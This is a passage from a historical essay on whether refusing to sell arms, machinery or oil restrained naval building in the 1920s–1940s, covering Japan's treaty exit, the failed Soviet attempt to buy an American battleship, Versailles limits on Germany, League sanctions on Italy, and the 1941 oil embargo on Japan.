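| Those few act together | Doubtful. Britain was divided over Japan, and the refusal left out France, Italy, Germany and Czechoslovakia. |
| The target is outside the group | Failed. Japan made all three at home. |
| Replacement takes longer than the dispute | Failed. Japan had nothing to replace. |

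The fourth condition is enough to decide the question, because a refusal to sell would have lost British and American firms a few possible orders and done the Japanese navy very little harm. Hall notes that Japan's limited shipbuilding capacity made it hard to expand the fleet quickly, but a foreign government could not reduce that capacity by refusing to sell ships.

Britain and the United States would have found it difficult even to agree on an embargo against Japan. Neville Chamberlain, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, and Warren Fisher at the Treasury wanted better relations with Japan, partly to save money on defence. In 1933 the head of the British army said that he "would rather fight the Americans than anybody else". The Admiralty leaned towards the United States, so a joint embargo was conceivable, but the British cabinet would have had to overrule some powerful people to agree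 to one.

The other powers also had no proven offence to punish. Japan had given lawful notice, and its declared tonnage was within the limits. An embargo in 1935 would have penalised it for using Article XXIII, and would probably have helped the Japanese admirals who were already calling the treaties an insult.

The same refusal would have had more effect around 1910, when Japan was ordering *Kongō* from Vickers. Japan would have lost a modern battlecruiser and a chance to learn from its builders. By 1935 it had already learned those lessons. It still imported oil, metals and machine tools, but withholding those would have been an embargo on industrial supplies rather than arms.

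### Was the threat of a race enough?

Even without control over supply, the treaties arguably had a strong sanction, because the United States could outbuild Japan and everyone knew it. On this view, the limits held until the mid-1930s because Japan expected to lose any race it started, and a refusal to sell would have added little.

The events of 1930 support this. The Japanese navy's chief of staff, Katō Kanji (not the Katō who signed in 1922), opposed the London terms because they gave Japan too few heavy cruisers. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi argued that rejecting them would start an arms race Japan could not win. According to Dingman, the American Secretary of State, Henry Stimson, also hinted that Britain and the United States would sign without Japan. Hamaguchi then obtained the emperor's support, and Katō gave way.

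Japan's finances supported the same conclusion. Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, described them two days before Japan gave notice, in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* (1934). The army and navy were taking about 47 percent of a budget of 2.19 billion yen. Government debt would reach an estimated 9.88 billion yen in 1936, against a national income of 10.6 billion in 1930, the latest figure he gave. Grew urged Washington to build up to treaty strength and keep the ratio "regardless of cost". He guessed that Japan would "under no circumstances invite a race" and would seek a compromise once it saw that the Americans were serious.

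The Japanese navy's reasons for secrecy are perhaps the best evidence that it expected its rivals to match what it built. A U.S. State Department telegram records the navy's argument in 1936 that publishing its plans would drag Japan into naval competition and bring about "a financially deplorable situation". Two years later, Japanese naval circles defended secrecy as indispensable to a country with the weaker fleet, according to Papers Past's *Navy Strength*. The navy would have had less reason to hide its plans if it had not expected rivals to respond by building more themselves.

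But fear of an arms race does not explain all the apparent compliance. Britain and the United States stayed well below many of their limits for years because they were reluctant to spend the money. Hall finds that the treaties had little effect on Japan's fleet after its initial cuts in capital ships. Japan built up to the limits and cheated on some ships. The threat of a race explains more of the restraint in capital ships. Japan had planned eight new battleships and eight battlecruisers, but it settled for ten existing ships and a long pause in building.

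American threats to outspend rivals did not always produce agreement. Just before the Geneva naval conference of 1927, Admiral Hilary Jones threatened Japan with a naval arms race backed by "unlimited wealth". The conference still failed, though a quarrel between the Americans and the British over cruisers had much to do with that.

The threat's effect also depended on who ran the Japanese navy. During 1933 the navy forced out senior officers who had supported the London treaty, and new regulations gave the chief of staff control over the size of the fleet. The cabinet could no longer overrule the navy as it had under Hamaguchi, who had died after a gunman shot him in 1930. Grew believed that the men now in charge assumed the United States would never build up to its limits. The previous decade gave them reason to assume this, and it helps explain why Grew's forecast of a compromise failed.

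Governments had also changed their minds about the economics of arms spending. In the 1920s, as Dingman points out, they believed that cutting it would make them richer. By the mid-1930s, borrowing and spending seemed to revive an economy, even if the money went on warships. Roosevelt funded 32 of them from a 1933 recovery programme meant to create jobs. A government that thought shipbuilding was helping to end its depression had less reason to fear an arms race.

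Building in earnest also gave the other side a reason to build. According to Hall, Japanese radicals pointed to the American programme of 1933 to win support, and the Japanese navy ordered ships that year to offset it. Grew hoped that more American ships would bring Japan back to negotiations, but in the short run they strengthened the people who wanted to leave. The sanction also depended on Congress paying for ships, because Britain could not afford a race and no other country could make the threat credible.

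Historians still disagree about whether the arrangement served the powers that relied on it. Hall concludes that after 1931 the limits restrained Britain and the United States more than Japan, though he credits them with letting Britain give up its naval supremacy to the Americans without a quarrel. Dingman summarizes a harsher view from the American naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison, who thought the US Navy would have been better prepared for war if the country had never signed a naval treaty. Naval Gazing doubts this, because neither Britain nor the United States would have paid for a much larger fleet, and the treaty limits gave admirals a fleet size to ask for when budgets were tight.

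Dingman also reports that many Japanese who had lived through the war came to a different view. They thought Japan had prospered under the limits and might have avoided war if its politicians had stood up to the admirals and generals. If they were right, Hamaguchi had judged the arms race correctly, and the American threat failed because men who judged it differently had taken over the decision.

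The threat to match Japanese naval building probably helped to win Japan's signature in 1922 and 1930, when civilians or moderate admirals who weighed the cost could still prevail. It was much weaker once they had lost control of the navy. By the time the Americans began to carry it out, Japan already had the facilities to build *Yamato*.

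## When did refusing to sell arms or machinery work?

Japan had its own arsenals, but most countries had no armour works or heavy-gun factory and had to rely on foreign sellers, who could suddenly back out. In August 1914 Britain seized two battleships that its yards were completing for the Ottoman Empire, which could not build replacements. But within about two weeks the Ottomans had taken over the German battlecruiser *Goeben* and the cruiser *Breslau*. *Goeben* enabled them to raid the Russian coast (Hauner 2004, *Stalin's Big-Fleet Program*). Britain could withhold its own ships, but it could not stop Germany from supplying others.

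The Soviet Union provides a longer test. Before the First World War, Russia had built battleships in its own yards, though Hauner reports that each took three years on average, compared with 18 to 20 months elsewhere. By the 1930s the country had lost much of this ability, and the largest warships its yards built before 1938 were cruisers of about 8,000 tons. Late in 1935 Joseph Stalin began planning an ocean-going navy larger than any other, and agents went abroad to buy what Soviet industry could not make.

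### The battleship no American firm would sell

The Soviet government's main buyer in the United States was the Carp Export and Import Corporation. Its president, Sam Carp, claimed to be a brother-in-law of the Soviet premier, Vyacheslav Molotov. According to Press Association's *Soviet Warships*, Carp later told a congressional committee that Moscow had commissioned him in 1936 to buy $100 million worth of battleships and other equipment.

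According to a wire report in the Evening Star's *Battleship Construction* (1937), the Soviets wanted a 35,000-ton ship with nine 16-inch guns, and then three more like it. They were also studying how Americans made guns and armour plate, and had invited American technicians to help set up plants in Russia. If that part of the plan had succeeded, the Soviet Union would not have needed a foreign seller after the first purchase.

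*Memorandum by the Chief of the Office of Arms and Munitions Control* records a conversation in the summer of 1937 between Joseph Green, who ran the State Department office that handled arms exports, and Carp's lawyer, a former congressman named Scott Ferris. Ferris asked how to overcome the government's objections to the order. Green replied that the obstacle was the Bethlehem Shipbuilding Corporation, which seemed unwilling to sign a contract.

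Admiral William Leahy, the acting Secretary of the Navy, explained why when Green telephoned him that August. Bethlehem knew that it could not provide the plans, materials or armament without constant help from the navy. Leahy doubted that it could make armour of the right quality by itself, and he was certain that it could not make 16-inch guns, which he believed only the navy's own arsenals could make at the time. He added that the navy was not prepared to enter into "active and prolonged cooperation" on a battleship for a foreign power.

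Leahy's doubt about the armour is surprising, because Bethlehem was a leading maker, but he may have meant that the firm relied on the navy's specifications and tests. His point about the guns is easier to accept, because the navy finished its largest guns itself.

Carp applied for export licences anyway. In September Leahy told Green that the navy would probably not object on grounds of secrecy to the export of nine 16-inch guns worth $2.25 million, ammunition worth $2.5 million and armour worth $275,100. He was less sure about three turrets worth $5 million. He also said President Franklin Roosevelt hoped the Russians would succeed in buying a battleship. But the navy would not help a private firm make the guns, and Leahy thought no private firm could make them alone.

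The New York Shipbuilding Corporation also hesitated. Green attributed this to the firm's belief that a battleship would be extremely difficult to build without continuous help from the navy. Nobody in Washington had banned the sale, but the navy could prevent it by withholding this help. Green called the navy's refusal to promise help "very necessary and proper".

American aircraft makers were much freer than shipbuilders to help the Soviets. In 1937, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Davies) to the Secretary of State* reported that an engineer from Vultee had arrived in Moscow to help build a factory for light combat planes. Consolidated was planning to send a dozen engineers to Taganrog. A Soviet official said he had also signed a technical assistance contract with Douglas. These companies could sell most of what the Soviets wanted from their own knowledge and experience, while a shipbuilder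 needed the navy for the most important parts of a battleship.

### Did the firms have other reasons?

Some people in the trade blamed Carp. In January 1938 Henry Sutphen, a vice president of the Electric Boat Company, told Green that he had refused to sell submarines to Carp and that no shipbuilder trusted Carp enough to sign a contract with him. Sutphen thought battleship contracts would have been easy to arrange through Amtorg, the official Soviet trading company in New York, or through an American the builders respected.

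Amtorg's director, David Rosoff, gave Green a different explanation. He had talked to people at Bethlehem and at Sperry, which made fire-control equipment, and to the naval architect William Francis Gibbs. All of them gave him the impression that they could not get a clear answer about government policy, especially from the navy. Green insisted that the policy was clear, and thought the firms were afraid of signing huge contracts that would take two or three years to complete and might cause them "endless difficulty".

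Some naval officers' attitudes made that fear reasonable. Leahy admitted that officers who opposed selling arms to a communist government might have made indiscreet remarks to the companies, but he dismissed these as personal opinions. Shipbuilders had more reason to take the remarks seriously because they depended on the same navy for future orders.

Gibbs was the most cautious. When the Soviets first approached him in August 1937, he refused to draw a battleship unless his own government wanted him to. He started work after a hint that it would approve. In the spring of 1938, with the plans ready, he still hesitated to sell them. He told Green that he lacked a definite enough official statement that the sale was consistent with government policy. He also feared trouble from hostile officers, and he thought Roosevelt might want the design for the US Navy.

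The design was for a battleship of about 60,000 tons. Leahy told Green it was nearly twice as big as any warship afloat and one and a half times as powerful. He saw an advantage in having an American yard build it, because the navy could take it over in an emergency. The Washington treaty had forbidden members at war from seizing ships this way, but it had expired in 1936. Even so, Leahy would not ask Gibbs to go ahead, and Green told Gibbs that no official could properly urge a citizen to make a particular sale.

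The Navy Department was not well organised to give a clear answer. In *Memorandum by the Assistant Chief of the Office of Arms and Munitions*, Yost noted "considerable crossing of wires" there. Leahy learned from Assistant Secretary Charles Edison that Gibbs had already submitted a plan, and found that no qualified officer had examined it.

The U.S. government finally sent its decisions to Gibbs's firm and the Soviet ambassador on 17 June 1938, according to the State Department's *Index* to its Soviet papers. Stalin had personally asked the American ambassador about the negotiations. The eventual plans were for ships of 45,000 tons with ten 16-inch guns, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Sunday Maritime Book Review* (2008), a discussion of a history of Stalin's fleet.

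Even with a clearer policy, the Soviet Union did not get the guns. Early in 1939 Carp and Ferris went back to the State Department about a bill before Congress that would allow the US Army and Navy to help other American republics build up their forces. Carp wanted Congress to extend it to all "friendly nations", so that the Soviet Union could buy guns and fire-control equipment directly from the US government. *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of Controls*, written by Green, records Carp's explanation that getting these from private manufacturers was one of his main problems. Green told him that Congress would never agree.

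This request is strong evidence for Leahy's account. Carp had every reason to buy from a private company if one could supply the guns, but after more than two years he was asking for a change in the law instead. Distrust of Carp probably added to the difficulty, but a more respectable agent would still have needed a manufacturer.

### Older equipment for Soviet destroyers

A Soviet naval mission of eight officers, led by Admiral Ivan Isakov, reached New York in early 1939, wanting to discuss destroyers. Gibbs told Green that Edison had assured him the government's letter about battleships also applied to destroyers. The Evening Post's *Naval Mission* (1939) reported speculation that the officers might also buy machinery for making armour plate.

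Destroyers did not need 16-inch guns or thick armour, so an American yard could build one much more easily than a battleship. The US Navy still controlled the newest equipment. In May it objected that Gibbs's destroyer design drew on confidential naval work. The U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to Gibbs and Cox, Inc* lists objections to the boilers, the electrical system, the torpedo tubes, the guns, the ammunition and the fire-control equipment.

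The navy offered to allow a design based on its 1933 specifications. The Soviets could have a Vickers type of fire-control system and older 4-inch and 3-inch guns without the ammunition or fuses, but not the latest 5-inch guns. The six-year-old design was of little use to a Soviet navy trying to catch up. According to *Memorandum by the Assistant Chief of the Division of European Affairs*, the Soviet ambassador, Konstantin Oumansky, told Henderson that the ships were too outmoded for his government to accept.

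Roosevelt then intervened, signing a memorandum after a long discussion with Edison. On 1 July the navy sent the State Department more favourable decisions. According to a note to Green's memorandum of these events, the naval advisers thought the Soviets could now get "destroyers and leaders of modern and efficient design". (Leaders were large destroyers that led a flotilla.) The ban on modern equipment had lasted about six weeks.

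*United States-Soviet Naval Relations in the 1930's* (Maddux, 1976) treats the Soviet negotiations as a case in which a president's policy depended on subordinate officers cooperating. The destroyer dispute suggests that Roosevelt could get at least some cooperation when he insisted. He seems to have pressed less hard over the battleship, which would have required the navy's help for years.

The Soviet Union invaded Poland on 17 September 1939. Ten days later the U.S. Navy wrote that its own building programme and the government's merchant-ship programme would tax American shipyards "to the utmost". The State Department told Gibbs's firm that there was therefore serious doubt whether the yards could build the Soviet ships. The navy said its policy had not changed.

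Lawyers, Guns & Money says that the United States suspended cooperation after the invasion. The official explanation was a shortage of shipyard capacity. The two accounts are compatible, because the yards were filling up and Roosevelt now had less reason to overrule the navy on Moscow's behalf. In November Gibbs told Green that all he wanted was "to give the project a decent burial".

### What the Soviets built without American help

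Without waiting for an American ship, the Soviet navy formally began building *Sovetsky Soyuz*, a battleship of about 58,000 tons, at Leningrad in July 1938. It planned 15 ships of this type and started four. The designers had studied the American plans and a 42,000-ton Italian proposal from Ansaldo but chose a design of their own.

Soviet factories made a 16-inch gun and tested it in 1940, but they had much more trouble with armour. The ship's design needed face-hardened side plates up to 420 millimetres thick, and the factories could not make cemented plates thicker than 230 millimetres. In November 1940 the navy accepted a less resistant type for plates over 200 millimetres. Many of these were brittle and failed their tests.

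The quantities were even further from what the navy needed. In 1939 the works delivered 1,800 of an expected 10,000 tonnes of armour, and inspectors rejected more than half of that delivery. Each battleship needed about 23,300 tonnes, which would have taken more than 25 years to produce at that year's rate of usable output. Output would presumably have risen, but the navy had planned to receive its first ships in 1943 and 1944.

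Other countries filled some of the gaps. The British firm Cammell Laird wanted £700,000 for turbines and a licence to make them. The Soviets used technical information from those negotiations to buy turbines from the Swiss firm Brown Boveri for £400,000. They ordered three for one battleship and a fourth as a pattern for a factory at Kharkov. The three arrived in 1939. Even with a working example and the right to copy it, the Kharkov factory had not finished a single turbine when Germany invaded in June 1941.

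Italy built the Soviets a large destroyer, *Tashkent*, and delivered it in 1939. Germany became a more important supplier after signing a non-aggression pact with the Soviet Union that August. Hauner writes that the Soviets mainly wanted naval equipment from Germany in return for wheat, manganese and petroleum. In 1940 Germany sold them an unfinished heavy cruiser, *Lützow*.

The Soviets also ordered twelve German 15-inch guns and six twin turrets for two new battlecruisers, because their own 12-inch guns and turrets were badly behind schedule. Krupp already had six incomplete turrets from a cancelled project. Soviet designers had to change the ships to fit the German turrets, and never received all the detailed data they needed. Deliveries were due to begin in October 1941, but Germany invaded in June and no turrets arrived.

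The Soviets cancelled one of the four battleships after finding 70,000 poor rivets in its hull. They stopped work on the other three in July 1941, when the most advanced, *Sovetsky Soyuz*, was about a fifth complete. They scrapped all three in the late 1940s.

American help would probably have eased the armour shortage, especially if it had included machinery and technicians. But the refusal was only one of several reasons Stalin failed to complete his fleet. Hauner argues that geography, competing demands on Soviet industry and postwar rebuilding would have prevented him from finishing it in his lifetime anyway.

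### A German lathe and Czech armour

A refusal to sell machinery might have affected even a country that made its own guns. Japan used a German lathe to turn the 18.1-inch guns of *Yamato*, each about 21 metres long. Accounts differ on who made the lathe and when Japan bought it. *Bismarck Lathe*, by the hobbyist johnsmachines, says that Wagner made it and Japan bought it in 1937. It also says that only Britain, the United States and Germany could make such a large lathe, and that Japan chose Germany so that the other two would not learn how big its new battleships were.

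The explanation about secrecy is plausible, given how hard Japan worked to hide the ships. The claim that Japan needed this lathe to make the guns is less certain. Kure Naval Arsenal had produced an experimental gun of nearly 19 inches around 1920, so it could perhaps have made the guns with older machines, though more slowly. A German refusal might have delayed the guns, but a British or American refusal would have made no difference, because Japan had another seller and did not want to ask Britain or the United States.

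Machine tools also last a long time. The same blogger reports that the *Yamato* lathe stayed in use at a factory until recently, when its owners arranged to move it to a museum. A buyer who is refused ammunition may eventually run out, but one who is refused a second lathe still has the first and can possibly keep making guns with it for decades.

Britain also depended on foreign plate for a time. During rearmament, the Admiralty bought Czech armour from the Vítkovice works in Moravia. Germany occupied the area in March 1939 and gained control of any plate still there. Losing this source could not have stopped British shipbuilding, because Britain's own works were already expanding. Britain could therefore risk buying abroad more easily than the Soviet Union could.

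The order also left less capacity for other buyers. Once the main naval powers began to rearm, they needed the output of their own armour plants and shipyards, and sometimes of other countries' plants too. A foreign customer could lose its place in the queue without anyone deciding to punish it, as the Soviet mission found in 1939.

### How the Allies restricted German arms making

The Treaty of Versailles went far beyond a refusal to sell arms to Germany. Article 168 allowed Germany to make war material only in factories that the main Allied powers had approved. Article 170 banned it from importing or exporting arms. Other articles limited its new armoured ships to 10,000 tons and forbade submarines. Allied inspectors worked inside Germany until early 1927, and Allied troops stayed in the Rhineland until 1930. The Allies could therefore restrict Germany's production at home as well as its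 supplies from abroad, but only because Germany had lost a war.

German companies and the German army moved some of the forbidden work abroad. In 1922 Krupp and other shipbuilders set up a design office in the Netherlands, usually known as IvS, to design submarines for foreign customers. Boats it designed for Spain and Finland later served as models for German U-boats. Krupp's engineers developed guns with Bofors in Sweden, and the arms maker Rheinmetall bought a factory at Solothurn in Switzerland. The army trained airmen and tank crews at secret schools in the Soviet Union.

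None of these host countries had signed the Versailles treaty, so the Allies had no simple way to make them enforce it. To stop the work, the Allies would have needed the cooperation of the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland and the Soviet Union.

Evading the limits helped Germany preserve knowledge more than it helped it produce weapons. Engineers could take submarine drawings abroad, but no one could secretly build a battleship in a German shipyard. The largest warships Germany started before 1935 were its "pocket battleships", which carried 11-inch guns and somewhat exceeded the 10,000-ton limit. Germany did not begin the first one until 1929.

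The restriction on capital ships collapsed quickly once the Allies stopped enforcing it. Adolf Hitler openly rejected the treaty's military limits in March 1935, and in June Britain agreed to a German fleet of up to 35 percent of the British fleet's tonnage. Germany began building two large battleships that year and *Bismarck*, which had 15-inch guns, in July 1936. The Allies had held back German battleships for about fifteen years, but Germany could still build them. Krupp had kept much of its expertise, and the treaty had allowed it to go on making some heavy guns.

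### Why buyers objected to arms licences

Governments also tried to regulate the arms trade as a whole. A convention signed at Saint-Germain in 1919 would have allowed members to license arms exports only for their own needs or those of other members' governments. The United States did not ratify it, and the other main producers were reluctant to accept limits that would leave American companies free to take their customers. The convention never became an effective system.

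Governments tried again at Geneva in 1925. The convention, signed on 17 June, required them to supervise arms exports through licences or declarations and to publish information about the trade. Countries with little arms industry saw two problems. They would need producing countries to approve their purchases, perhaps during a crisis, while a country that made its own weapons needed nobody's permission. Publishing trade figures would also reveal what they bought but not what the producers made for their own forces.

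Both complaints were fair. A producer could describe a licence as a safeguard against reckless sales, but it also gave the producer power over the buyer. A rule that applied only to trade would not cover the arms that countries made for themselves, and the countries best able to start a large war could make most of what they needed. The convention never came into force because too few governments ratified it.

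The buyers' objections also suggest that threatening to refuse supplies gives a government a reason to build its own factories or find another seller first. The Soviet Union was trying to do both in 1937, when it sought American technicians as well as American guns.

### How long could a refusal hold?

Sellers could keep a country with no heavy industry from getting a modern battleship for as long as they all refused, but such unity was rare. The Ottomans found another supplier in two weeks, and even the Soviet Union, which few governments trusted, could deal with Italy, Switzerland and Germany.

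The Soviet Union was nevertheless the kind of buyer that a joint refusal could have hurt most. It had the money and ambition to build capital ships, but it could not yet make enough thick armour or complete its turbines. Britain's armour makers had taken about seven years to recover, and the Soviet Union was starting from a weaker position, so a refusal by all the leading producers might have delayed its battleships by a decade. Because of the war, we cannot know how accurate that guess is.

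Japan and Germany were harder to hold back by refusing sales because each had skilled workers and established arms makers. Withholding a lathe or another specialised machine might have delayed Japan by months, or perhaps a few years if it could not adapt older equipment. The Allies held Germany back for longer, but they needed inspectors and restrictions on German factories as well as a ban on imports.

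Political interests could also change before the buyer became self-sufficient. By November 1941, two years after Gibbs had given up on the Soviet ships, the United States was supplying the Soviet Union as a partner against Germany, and in 1944 it lent the Soviet navy a cruiser.

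## Could oil, scrap and metals be withheld instead?

Japan could build its own battleships but relied on imported oil to fuel them. In the late 1930s its wells produced less than a tenth of the oil it used. About four-fifths came from the United States, and most of the rest from the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. The United States also supplied roughly three-quarters of Japan's imported scrap iron, about nine-tenths of its imported copper and well over half of its imported machine tools, although Japan bought some tools elsewhere, such as the German lathe for *Yamato*'s guns. Among alloy metals, the United States mined most of the world's molybdenum, but most nickel, which armour makers needed, came from Canada.

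Withholding metals would have been a poor way to stop warship construction, because a navy needs only a small part of a country's steel and can usually get it before other users. At the end of October 1941, a year after American scrap shipments had stopped, the head of Japan's Planning Board, Teiichi Suzuki, still expected up to 4.3 million tons of steel in the next fiscal year. The figure comes from *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, a study that former Japanese officers prepared for the US Army after the war. Even if *Yamato*'s 60,000-odd tons had all been steel, building the ship over four years would have used less than half of one percent of that amount each year.

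Oil gave outsiders much more leverage over Japan, because the Japanese fleet was one of the largest users of oil and could not run on any fuel the country had in quantity.

### Why nobody cut off Japan's oil over the naval treaties

When Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the naval treaties, the United States had no legal way to threaten Japan's oil supply in response. The most-favoured-nation clause in a 1911 commercial treaty barred the United States from singling out Japanese trade for retaliation, according to *Relations With Japan 1938-1940*, the State Department's account of its own policy. The president also had no general power to stop exports of ordinary goods in peacetime until Congress passed the Export Control Act in July 1940.

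Congress could have changed the law sooner, but Japan had broken no treaty by giving notice, and American voters disliked anything that looked like sanctions. In the 1941 *Memorandum by Miss Ruth Bacon of the Division of Far Eastern Affairs*, Bacon told the State Department that the other oil producers had refused to join an embargo unless the United States promised military help if trouble followed. She was explaining the decisions of the late 1930s, but the Dutch were hardly better able to defend their oilfields in 1935.

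Japan had also begun to protect itself with a 1934 law that required oil importers, including the foreign companies, to keep six months' supply in the country. The foreign companies discussed withholding crude oil in response, but did not do so.

Threatening an embargo would also have been out of proportion to the dispute. In its account, the State Department wrote that a substantial embargo against a strong country "involves serious risk of war" unless superior force stands behind it. The department was defending its record of letting oil go to Japan until 1941, so it had a motive to stress the danger. Even so, it is hard to imagine any government running that risk over cruiser tonnage when the treaties were meant to save money and avoid a quarrel.

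### Why the League did not embargo Italy's oil

In October 1935, while the naval limits were running out, Italy invaded Ethiopia, a far graver offence than breaching those limits. From 18 November, members of the League of Nations stopped selling Italy arms, refused it credit and stopped buying its goods. That month they also considered adding oil, coal, iron and steel to the sanctions, but they put the proposal off and never adopted it.

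In February 1936 a committee of experts concluded that a universal oil embargo would take three to three and a half months to become fully effective. If only League members took part, the embargo would just make oil harder and more expensive for Italy to buy. It would work if the United States, which was not a member, limited its sales to their normal level before 1935.

An embargo that began on 12 February, when the committee finished, would have reached full effect in the second half of May, after Italian troops had entered Addis Ababa on 5 May. An embargo that began with the other sanctions in November could have reached full effect by early March, but the army might not have felt it even then. The experts put Italy's stocks at 700,000 to 800,000 tonnes or more, and its use in the war at 20,000 to 30,000 tonnes a month. If the army in Africa had been supplied first, it could have fought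 for about two years on those stocks.

Ristuccia's working paper *1935 Sanctions Against Italy* estimates how restricting oil supplies would have affected Italian industry. It models monthly demand for crude oil from January 1930 to December 1935, using output, wages and import prices, and projects that demand into the months of the sanctions. The result depended almost entirely on what level of exports the United States treated as "normal". In the year to June 1935, American crude had reached Italy in only one month, August 1934, when about 11,400 tonnes arrived. If the United States had allowed that amount each month, Italian industrial production would have fallen by 28 percent from March to June 1936, or hardly at all if the Italian government had doubled the price of oil relative to wages. If the United States had allowed only the average since 1930, about 2,000 tonnes a month, production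 would have fallen by some 80 percent.

Crude was a small part of Italy's oil because the country had few refineries and bought much of its fuel already refined. The published version of the paper, *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (2006), widens the test and finds that Italy was vulnerable to an embargo that included oil residuals, the heavy products left after refining. This makes the League's decision look worse as far as Italian industry is concerned, but it does not change the army's position.

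Italy's oil stocks make it very doubtful that an embargo would have forced Benito Mussolini out of Ethiopia "within a week", as he supposedly told Adolf Hitler in 1938. The remark comes from the memoirs of Hitler's interpreter, and historians have often used it to argue that the League threw away an easy victory. Mussolini may have been exaggerating how narrowly he had escaped, or he may not have known how much oil he had.

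*Collective failure* (Strang, 2024) gives reasons for the League's decision besides the technical one. Britain feared an Italian attack, and France wanted to keep Italy as an informal ally against Germany. The United States produced two-thirds of the world's oil, but Roosevelt could not impose an embargo under its neutrality law. American oil shipments to Italy rose fivefold during the crisis.

The delay also gave Italy time to prepare. Its wholesale oil price index rose about 41 percent between June and November 1935 in expectation of an embargo. In October the government took over all oil imports, and it kept domestic prices high to discourage use. Ristuccia contrasts the League's gradual approach with the later view that sanctions should be imposed all at once, before the target can build up stocks.

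### From a polite request to frozen dollars

The United States later put pressure on Japan in the same gradual way. This pressure was a response to Japan's war in China, which began in 1937, and then to its advance into southeast Asia, and was unrelated to naval limits.

| Date | American step | Goods affected |
|---|---|---|
| July 1938 | "Moral embargo": the State Department asks firms not to sell aircraft to countries that bomb civilians | Aircraft and parts; from 1939 also aircraft materials and plans for making high-quality aviation petrol |
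| July 1939 | Six months' notice to end the 1911 commercial treaty | None directly, but an embargo became lawful in January 1940 |
| August 1940 | Refusal of export licences | Aviation petrol and most machine tools |
| October 1940 | Ban on scrap exports, except to Britain and the Western Hemisphere | Iron and steel scrap |
| Winter 1940–41 | Further restrictions | Copper, lead, zinc, aluminium, pig iron and many oil products |
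| 26 July 1941 | Freeze of Japanese assets | Anything Japan wanted to pay for in dollars |
| 1 August 1941 | New limits on oil exports | Aviation grades banned, other oil cut to pre-war amounts |

The moral embargo had no legal force, yet it stopped aircraft sales to Japan. That ended almost all American arms exports to Japan, which bought few American weapons apart from aircraft. Later restrictions were less effective. The ban on aviation petrol covered only the higher octane grades, and Japan bought large quantities just below the limit.

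The United States kept selling Japan ordinary oil for another year. In September 1940 Ambassador Grew warned that Japan might answer a drastic embargo with "some sudden stroke" by its army or navy. Bacon explains that Washington expected Japan to attack British or Dutch colonies and wanted time to rearm first. By the summer of 1941 she thought the danger had eased, because Germany's attack on the Soviet Union had left Japan exposed on all sides and less likely to move quickly against the Indies.

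The final step was to freeze Japanese assets. Roosevelt announced in *Statement on the Executive Order on Freezing Japanese and Chinese Assets* (1941) that the government now controlled every financial and trade transaction involving Japanese interests, so Japan needed permission both to ship American oil and to pay for it. The rules still allowed it some oil. *No Oil for Japan* (Nelson Evening Mail, 1941) reported on 4 August that the new export order let other oil products go abroad under licence, in their usual or pre-war quantities.

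Officials then left the applications unanswered. U.S. State Department papers show the Treasury's Foreign Funds Control "holding without action" a group of requests to pay for Latin American exports from Japan's blocked accounts. Officials were also debating whether to make Japan first spend any money it held outside those accounts. The freeze thus affected sellers outside the United States, since Japan needed dollars to pay them too. Historians still disagree about whether Roosevelt intended a complete cut-off or his officials created one by delay. Miller (2023), in *Bankrupting the Enemy*, argues that the United States drove Japan into international bankruptcy to deter its aggression. Britain and the Dutch also froze Japanese trade, which closed off the main alternative suppliers.

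### How long would Japan's oil last?

Outsiders did not know how much oil Japan had. In June 1941 the American naval attaché in Tokyo collected estimates ranging from 6 million tons (a Dutch source) to nearly 10.8 million (the British), and thought the higher one closer to the truth. *Japanese naval oil storage on 27 June 1941* (2024), a blog summary of his report, adds that the Dutch source put annual use at about 5 million tons of crude oil and 940,000 tons of petrol. At that rate, an embargo would exhaust Japan's stocks in about one year by the lower estimate and nearly two by the higher.

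The Japanese planners' own figure that October was 8.4 million tons, not counting what the navy had stored at its forward bases. They forecast what would happen if Japan went to war and captured the oilfields of southeast Asia:

| Year of war | Expected new supply (million tons) | Used or set aside (million tons) | Left at year's end (million tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.85 | 6.70 | 2.55 |
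| Second | 2.60 | 5.00 | 0.15 |
| Third | 5.30 | 4.75 | 0.70 |

The third column is calculated from the other figures. Even if everything went to plan, Japan would have had about eleven days' supply left at the end of the second year. Without the captured oil, it would have run out well before then. Suzuki did not think synthetic petrol could fill the gap, as Japanese factories could not yet make it in useful quantities.

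The navy had reached a similar conclusion in July. Admiral Osami Nagano, its chief of staff, told the emperor that the fleet had enough oil for a year and a half of war, and doubted that it could win a sweeping victory in that time. Suzuki thought the blockade would bring Japan down within two years. Morton reports both warnings in *Japan's Decision for War*, an American army history. Nagano advised reaching an agreement with the United States, while Suzuki pressed for an immediate choice between war and peace and urged a war to seize resources.

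Japan was using 5 million tons of oil a year, so each month of negotiation consumed more than 400,000 tons. On 6 September an imperial conference ordered the forces to be ready for war by early October. On 24 September the army and navy chiefs asked the government to decide by 15 October. After a change of cabinet, another conference on 5 November set the attack for early December, unless talks succeeded by 1 December. Suzuki had said that if war began in December, Japan would have to take the oilfields within four or five months, and that if it began in March, the country would run out of oil in the middle of the second year and have to stop fighting.

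American planners were counting on the same months to reinforce the Philippines. They expected to finish by March 1942, and *The Fatal Turn*, a chapter of the US Army's history of Pacific strategy, reports that they did not expect an attack before the spring. Delay therefore helped the United States at Japan's expense, and both sides knew it. In the autumn of 1941, Time magazine wrote that Japan "must move or renounce her imperialist ambitions" before its oil was gone.

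### Did the embargo cause the war?

The argument that the embargo caused the war rests on how little Japan had prepared for it. According to *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy*, the naval staff had made only an "extremely rough" study of total war against Britain and the United States by March 1941. Japanese leaders moved into southern Indochina to frighten the Dutch into selling them oil, and the American response completely surprised them. It "virtually forced" them to plan a war against the United States, Britain and the Netherlands, and by mid-August the army and navy had agreed on a strategy.

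Former officers had an obvious interest in this version, which makes the war look like self-defence. The surprise is also a little hard to believe. JACAR's *The US bans oil exports to all aggressor countries* recounts that the acting secretary of state, Sumner Welles, had warned the Japanese ambassador on 24 July that this would happen. But the warning came only a day before the troops entered southern Indochina, and after three years of half-measures the Japanese may not have believed it.

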